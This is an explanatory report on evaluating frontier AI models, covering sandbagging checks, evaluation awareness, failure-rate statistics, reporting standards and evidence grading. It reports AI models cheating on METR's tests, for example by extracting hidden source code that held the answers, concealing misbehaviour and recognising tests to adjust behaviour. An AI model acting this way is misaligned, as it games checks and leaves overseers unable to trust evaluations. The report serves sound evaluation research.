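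Before treating a low score as evidence that a model can't do the tasks, a developer has to rule out other explanations. Different prompts and harnesses should give similar scores, and a larger budget should no longer help. Skilled people should have completed the tasks with the same tools, because otherwise the tasks may be faulty. Someone should also have read the transcripts of the failed attempts to confirm that the model tried and got the work wrong. If it refused instead, the developer can test a version without safeguards, or count the refusals as successes and check whether the score is still below the threshold. Even then, the result only shows that the model fails with current tools, and users may find better ones after release.

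Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out. The evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove the skill or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered every question correctly in two versions of this test and scored 99.6% in a third. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, compared with 0% in the versions without the incentive. A model that doubts the threat has less reason to act on it, so the high scores are weaker evidence against sandbagging than they appear.

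### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. METR (2026) tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

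| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR's reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating.

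The right scoring rule depends on the claim. Treating cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of how much legitimate work a model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. In a hacking test, cheating can itself be evidence of danger. If the invented developer's model broke into the computer that records the scores, it would not have reached the pump controls, but it would have shown a skill that an attacker could use. A developer should choose the rule before testing, as it does with the pass mark.

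METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its outside assessment depended partly on internal evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for tests of what a model tends to do. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. It may also behave worse, because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, *EvalDetectBench*).

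In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental OpenAI model at an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between the two stages, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), one of the Apollo researchers.

Some figures from 2026 are higher. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Neo Research tested three Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and counted how often each recognised the test and adjusted its answers. The rates were 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The researchers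 attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning. These percentages come from different scenarios and definitions, so they do not show a trend.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they make this distinction unprompted or whether it changes their behaviour.

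Testers also can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that six openly available models had internal signals that separated test questions from ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. Counting stated suspicions therefore probably underestimates how often models suspect a test, although the six models are much smaller than frontier models and part of the signal may reflect the different style of benchmark questions.

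There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. The effect can be small. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers compared a model's responses with and without a sentence in its reasoning that mentioned being in a safety test. The sentence raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points in matched comparisons, while a sentence about a capability test made no clear difference.

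Testers have responded differently to signs that models know they are being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. OpenAI published its results for Astra but revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days later to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Other researchers think the tests still provide important evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals.

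The International Network asks evaluators to report when a model says it is aware of being tested, and to discuss how that awareness might affect the results. Neither the network's guide nor OpenAI's goes much further. The network's guide does not cover tests of behavioural tendencies, and OpenAI says more work is needed on how the choice of harness affects them.

Better results on these tests could be a bad sign. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since OpenAI would then probably notice worse tendencies too. If future models show far fewer such faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal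 systems.

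## What tests without a failure show about rare harm

A test for severe harm often finds no failures. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations, and its model never helps with an attack. Customers will soon hold 10 million conversations with the model, and the developer wants to know in how many of them the model could help with an attack.

### The bound from a clean test

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05, so

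upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n* if *n* is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
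| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The developer's 3,000 conversations without a failure are therefore consistent with about 10,000 failures among its customers. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Even one failure in a million may be too high a rate for a popular model. People send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), and each billion would produce about 1,000 failures at that failure rate.

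### How the assumptions break

The bound applies only if the test conversations resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in real use could be much higher than a test without failures suggests.

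OpenAI's remedy is deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these conversations as tests far less often, within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic. Forecasts based on these simulations could still be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

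The upper bound on the failure rate also holds only if the runs are independent. If the 3,000 conversations consist of 300 scenarios with ten variations each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The test is then equivalent to about 810 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. This is only a rough correction, and the developer would have to guess the correlation, since a test without failures provides no information about how failures cluster.

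The system has to stay the same too, but developers keep changing prompts, tools and safeguards after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical misbehaviour they tracked varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions may explain part of this. Fixing a failure also changes the system, so a developer that adds the clean runs from before a fix to those from after it is assuming that the fix introduced no new fault.

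The last assumption is that nobody is searching for failures. The bound treats each request as a random draw, but an attacker chooses requests and can try again. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model, rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst rewording. Repeating a question without rewording it also works. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

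All of this assumes that the testers recognise a failure when it happens. If their automated grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Why testing alone cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Two papers from 1993 explain how little a test without a failure can prove about such systems.

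Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Suppose the software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing as

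*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a period without a failure gives only even odds of another equally long one. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who already trusts the software needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. The observer has to believe before the test that the chance is 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

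A good record with earlier products also gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a company's methods have worked on all *n* previous products, and nothing else is known, the chance that they work on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Anthropic relied on such similarity when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1.

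Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also considered having three teams each write a version of the same program, with the versions voting on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more shared errors than there would be if the versions failed independently. Similarly, a developer that surrounds a model with several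 safeguards can multiply their failure rates only if a request that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly, and accept that testing can establish very high reliability for these. The exception helps AI developers, who can run many copies of a language model at once. If a task takes an hour, 3 million runs would take 342 years on one copy but less than two weeks on 10,000 copies. At $20 a run they would cost $60 million, though short conversations are much cheaper. So for a chatbot, doing enough runs may be easier than making them realistic and independent.

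Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not need near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### Combining a weak belief with clean tests

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. Experts can rarely justify a complete prior, but conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits this method to Bishop and colleagues. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor updates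 every prior that fits the experts' beliefs and keeps the least favourable result.

Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that the invented developer's model fails at most once in a million conversations, and will say nothing more. The developer wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts half the probability at exactly one in a million and the other half just above 1 in 1,000. A lower rate for the second half would satisfy the claim, and a higher one would make a clean test less likely. The chance of 3,000 clean runs is 99.7% at the first rate and about 5% at the second, so the probability that the claim is true is at least

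(0.5 × 0.997) / (0.5 × 0.997 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

The same test provides almost no evidence for a stricter claim. If the developer claims a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the second chance becomes 97% and the result is 51%, barely above the starting point. Reaching 95% would require about 327,000 runs without a failure.

The result is the probability that the claim is true, which a confidence bound does not give, but it depends on the experts' starting belief. If the experts had started at 10% instead of 50%, the result for the easier claim would be 69%. For a frontier model, much of the evidence behind such a belief would come from the developer. The calculation still assumes that the runs are independent, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated.

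### Forecasting from the riskiest queries in a small test

A pass-or-fail result can hide large differences in risk. Two queries can both get safe answers in a test, although one would get a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to estimate risks that a small test is unlikely to reveal. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then predict the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

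The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores. For each of these, they calculate the share of queries that score at least as high. They then plot the logarithm of that share against the score, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

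Suppose, with made-up figures, that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries each produce the behaviour at least once in a million tries, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least once in 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries then cuts the number of zeros in the number of tries from six to four, or by a third. If this pattern holds, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

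Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

- With 900 queries used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.
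- Across all the settings for worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten.
- The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

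To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, rather than any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

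The method forecasts only for larger numbers of the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any that had been checked.

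In 2026 Angell and colleagues introduced a method that doesn't require a fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample answers from this unsafe version. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. An outside tester would need access to the model's parameters to use the method, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small open models.

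*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of estimate to two frontier models and ten open ones. It measures how often a prompt makes a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the model and with the set of prompts the researchers treated as typical use, so a developer would still need to know what its users will ask.

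## Reporting tests so that outsiders can judge them

Outsiders can check a developer's arithmetic only if the developer discloses what went into the test. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that its model completed 24% of the attack moves. From that figure alone, a reader can't tell whether the model completed 24 of 100 or 96 of 400, how many moves came from the same network, or how many tries the model had at each move.

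In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about its tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks, and an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. The system card itself must contain all the information, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

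### What each omission hides

The criteria fall into six groups. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied them to three system cards from spring 2025 and found examples of what readers can miss when a card omits a detail.

Under the criteria on threat relevance, developers should state the type of attacker, the weapon and the capability that the test measures. They should also state any results that they would treat as ruling the capability in or out, say whether they chose these before testing, and give a sample question with an answer. Without these details, readers can't judge how relevant the test is to the threat. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample, so Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required planning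 or only recall of facts.

Nine criteria cover how the developer built and scored the test: the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed with one another. The developer also names any language model used as a grader, because such graders sometimes give higher scores to models from their own family. Without these details, a reader can't tell how much of a score is due to the format or the grader. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up in the easier format.

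For elicitation, developers report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how hard they tried to bypass them, and what prompts, tools and budget the model had. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model was unable to answer, refused, or was poorly prompted.

Under the criteria on model performance, a report should give summary scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% on average with the standard setup and 68.8% in its best run. With extra software, a larger budget and the best of five answers, the average rises to 63.7%. Someone who saw only the first figure would underestimate what a determined user could get from the model.

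Readers need a baseline to interpret a score. For a human baseline, developers should report who took the test, how they were recruited, how much time they had and what they scored. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. For one of the six, though, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did.

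The last group concerns interpretation. Developers explain which evidence led to their conclusion and what results would have changed it. They also predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, say how long staff had to consider the results before release, and describe notable disagreements. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release, or whether the staff who ran the tests objected to it.

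### Scoring a report

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements. A report gets 1 point for meeting the minimum and most or all of the further requirements, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Graders score each test separately but apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so usually no more than 23 apply to one test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They give half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

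A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it states that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party, called an attestation. The reader then has to trust that party. An attestation that it checked the work is stronger evidence than one that it received the documents. Often the developer can avoid the need for an attestation by redacting part of the material, such as the name of a pathogen in a sample question.

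A high score is not evidence that the test was good or the model safe, because on several criteria a developer can earn full credit by admitting that it did not do something. If it never compared its automated grader with human experts, a brief explanation is enough. It also gets credit for stating whether it registered its interpretation in advance, even if the answer is no. A developer could therefore use tasks that its model had already seen, leave its grader unchecked, give its staff one afternoon to consider the results, and still get full marks by disclosing all of this. The people scoring the report also cannot confirm from the document that the disclosures are true. A full report does, however, give readers the information they need to find the flaws.

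### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, then all three analysts met to settle differences, by majority vote if necessary. For Gemini, only one analyst made the first assessment. The team sent its judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

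The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, counting alternatives once, and fully met eight. So developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For the virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

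No report met the other seven criteria. The most notable gaps were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Developers may fear that elicitation details would help attackers or competitors, in which case they could provide an attestation instead. That is a weaker excuse for not stating what would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Reed and colleagues wanted to know how these results would combine to raise the risk rating.

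All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently. The reports also predate the standard, so the companies could not have written them to meet it. But the analysts chose some of the most detailed reports of their time, so typical reporting was probably worse.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the system cards of 2026. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used a broader measure to score the documentation of 50 models automatically, for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%, with the largest losses on deceptive behaviour. These scores can't replace STREAM scores because they cover a model's documentation as a whole, and a developer could do well on them while leaving out the details of a particular biological test.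 McCaslin and colleagues expected that STREAM would be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, since many of the same questions apply.

### Results that never reach the report

STREAM scores apply only to tests that a developer chooses to report. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, found that recent system cards from several of the largest developers contained very little about why they included some benchmarks or whether the company had run others. Outsiders can't tell from a list of tests whether a company ran one and left it out, but they can see when a whole subject is missing. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biology, with no internal or external tests of chemical risk.

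A developer can also test several variants of a model and report only one. Suppose ten nearly identical variants each have a true success rate of 30%, and each attempts 100 independent tasks. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 23% on average. If the system card gives only that score, the model looks seven percentage points less capable than it is, even though the score was reported accurately. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies testing multiple variants to do well on specific benchmarks of general ability, where they want high scores. They say the same practice could become a problem for safety tests.

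McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards, because neither set of results is enough alone. If a report gives only results with safeguards, the model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Results without safeguards don't show whether the safeguards work, and they can also understate capability. In two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to stop a model from refusing may also make it less capable.

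### What registering tests in advance can prevent

Most countries require medical researchers to register their trials in advance, but AI research venues have no such rule. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that registration lets reviewers distinguish predictions from explanations devised afterwards. Carro and colleagues propose a voluntary protocol in which evaluators register their goals, design and analysis before running a test. Evaluators may change the plan later if they document and justify the change.

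*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a strict form of preregistration. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered the finished plan on 25 March 2026, including rules for which future models they would test or exclude. Six eligible models came out later. Because they did not exist at registration, nobody could have adjusted the plan to suit their results.

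Comparing a registered, dated plan with the final report can show whether a developer moved its pass mark, dropped a planned test or reported only the best of several planned analyses. The plan is useful only if someone makes that comparison. In another made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American institutes before testing that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

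Registration is less effective when the developer already has the model. The developer could run the test privately, register a plan knowing that the model will pass, and run the test again. An outsider would need access to the developer's records to rule this out. Registration also doesn't fix a test that is too hard or a pass mark that is too lenient.

Developers cannot plan everything in advance, because elicitation depends on trying things and changing them, and a model may cheat in a way that nobody expected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change they make while refining a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. Readers can then judge whether the final version was a fair test.

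### Models that only the developer uses

Staff may use a model for weeks before its system card appears. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on 7 April. Models used internally can have access to a company's code and training systems, and some versions lack the usual safeguards.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a common format for reporting the risks of internal use to regulators. The format fits laws in California, New York and the European Union but goes beyond their requirements. Developers would write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would cover harm that a model causes on its own initiative and harm by insiders who misuse, alter or steal the model. For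 each, the developer would report on means, motive and opportunity.

| | Evidence about the model | Evidence about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at AI research and hacking; ability to hide its reasoning | Help with weapons or hacking beyond what public models give |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unmonitored; past misbehaviour | Background checks; breaches of security rules |
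| Opportunity | Its permissions; the share of known bad actions that monitors catch | Who can use, retrain or copy it; logs of their use |

Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the means to cause harm to weaken as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on controls that may fail, so developers should regularly test those controls with simulated attacks. In the long run, the case for safety will probably rest mostly on the model's lack of motive, which is hard to measure because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching.

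The developer has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that from public AI systems and other tools. This baseline will rise as public models become more capable. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar effect in test reports, where comparing each model only with other models can hide a dangerous level of ability.

A model is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a new model or an unforeseen incident undermines the existing safety case, the developer sends an update within 14 days. The deadline for Mythos Preview, counted from its first internal use, would have been 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. Otherwise the developer reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

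The report includes the strongest arguments against its conclusion and gives the reason for leaving out any evidence. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR said that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act on its own. Prompts and scoring rules go in a technical annex, and for chemical and biological tests the developer follows the STREAM reporting standard. Details of defences against insiders could help a malicious employee, so they go to the regulator in a confidential annex.

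The public would see only a redacted summary, so outside scrutiny depends largely on whether regulators have the staff to assess the full version. The developer also decides whether its own safety case still holds. If it wrongly judges a change to be minor, the regulator may not learn of the change until the next quarterly report.

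## Grading the strength of a single piece of evidence

Readers of a complete test report still have to decide how much weight each result deserves. Frontier AI has no settled method for this, but medicine, financial auditing and chemical safety do. Auditors and chemical regulators also work largely with evidence supplied by the company they are judging.

### How medical guidelines grade certainty

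Many medical guidelines use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. As *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials* explains, a GRADE rating expresses how confident a doctor can be that an estimate of a treatment's effect is correct. It covers one outcome, such as strokes, and all the studies of that outcome together. There are four levels:

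- **High:** the graders are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

*Protocol for the practice guideline for traditional Chinese medicine preventive treatment*, a plan for an insomnia guideline, sets out the usual steps. Study design determines the starting level. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies start at low, because people who chose a treatment may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

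Graders then look for five problems. The studies may have limitations, such as many patients dropping out. Their results may be inconsistent with one another. The evidence may be indirect, because the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question. It may be imprecise, usually because there were too few patients. Or there may be publication bias, where researchers published favourable results and left others unpublished. According to *Cardiovascular Disease and Chronic Endodontic Infection*, a systematic review that used GRADE, each of the first four problems lowers the grade by one level if serious and by two if very serious. Graders record publication bias only as suspected or undetected.

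Three findings can raise the grade of an observational study. A large effect raises it by one or two levels. A dose-response gradient, where larger doses go with larger effects, raises it by one. Evidence that the known distortions would have hidden the effect also raises it by one. For example, if sicker patients were more likely to get a drug and still did better than the others, their poorer health cannot explain the result.

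GRADE treats a proxy measure as indirect evidence. Suppose a randomised trial with 60 patients finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the manufacturer claims that it prevents strokes. The trial's evidence starts at high quality. It loses one level because the trial didn't count strokes and another because 60 patients are too few for a precise estimate, so the evidence on strokes is low quality. The *Italian Association of Clinical Endocrinologists (AME) position statement* is stricter. It gives surrogate end points, the medical term for proxy measures, as an example of very low quality evidence, the same level as reports on individual patients.

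When several outcomes matter, GRADE recommends using the lowest grade for any outcome as the overall grade, rather than averaging the grades. *Intramedullary Nail versus Dynamic Compression Plate Fixation in Treating Humeral Shaft Fractures*, a review of operations for broken upper arms, followed this recommendation.

### How auditors rank evidence by its source

GRADE has no separate step for asking who supplied the evidence, but financial auditors ask this about every document. In the United States, they follow *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It separates the amount of evidence from its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability, and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. By this rule, a developer could not compensate for a poor multiple-choice test by adding 10,000 questions of the same kind.

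Reliability depends mainly on where the evidence comes from. A knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than one inside it. Evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. A company's records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them. Before using those records, auditors have to test either whether they are accurate and complete or whether the controls keep them so.

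Several of the rules would apply to a frontier developer with little change:

- Asking staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion. Auditors can also inspect records or repeat a procedure themselves, which for an AI test would mean reading the original transcripts and rerunning some of the tasks.
- Watching a procedure is evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when an auditor is watching. Models that recognise a test create a similar problem.
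- If auditors pick out suspicious items, they cannot project the results to all the others. A handful of alarming transcripts therefore can't give a failure rate.
- If a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, auditors have to find out how the company received it and whether the company changed it. This rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB (2025). In AI, it would cover a third-party evaluator's findings that reach readers only through the developer's system card.
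- If the company hired a specialist, auditors consider whether it could influence the specialist's judgement. The more it could, and the more the conclusion depends on the specialist, the more persuasive the evidence has to be. Developers also hire contractors to attack their models or run uplift studies.

An auditor who doubts a company's inventory can go to the warehouse and count it. AI testing has no equivalent check, because nobody can count the attacks that a model would make possible. Rules about sources can therefore establish that a test result is genuine, but not that it predicts harm.

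### Good Laboratory Practice and the Klimisch categories

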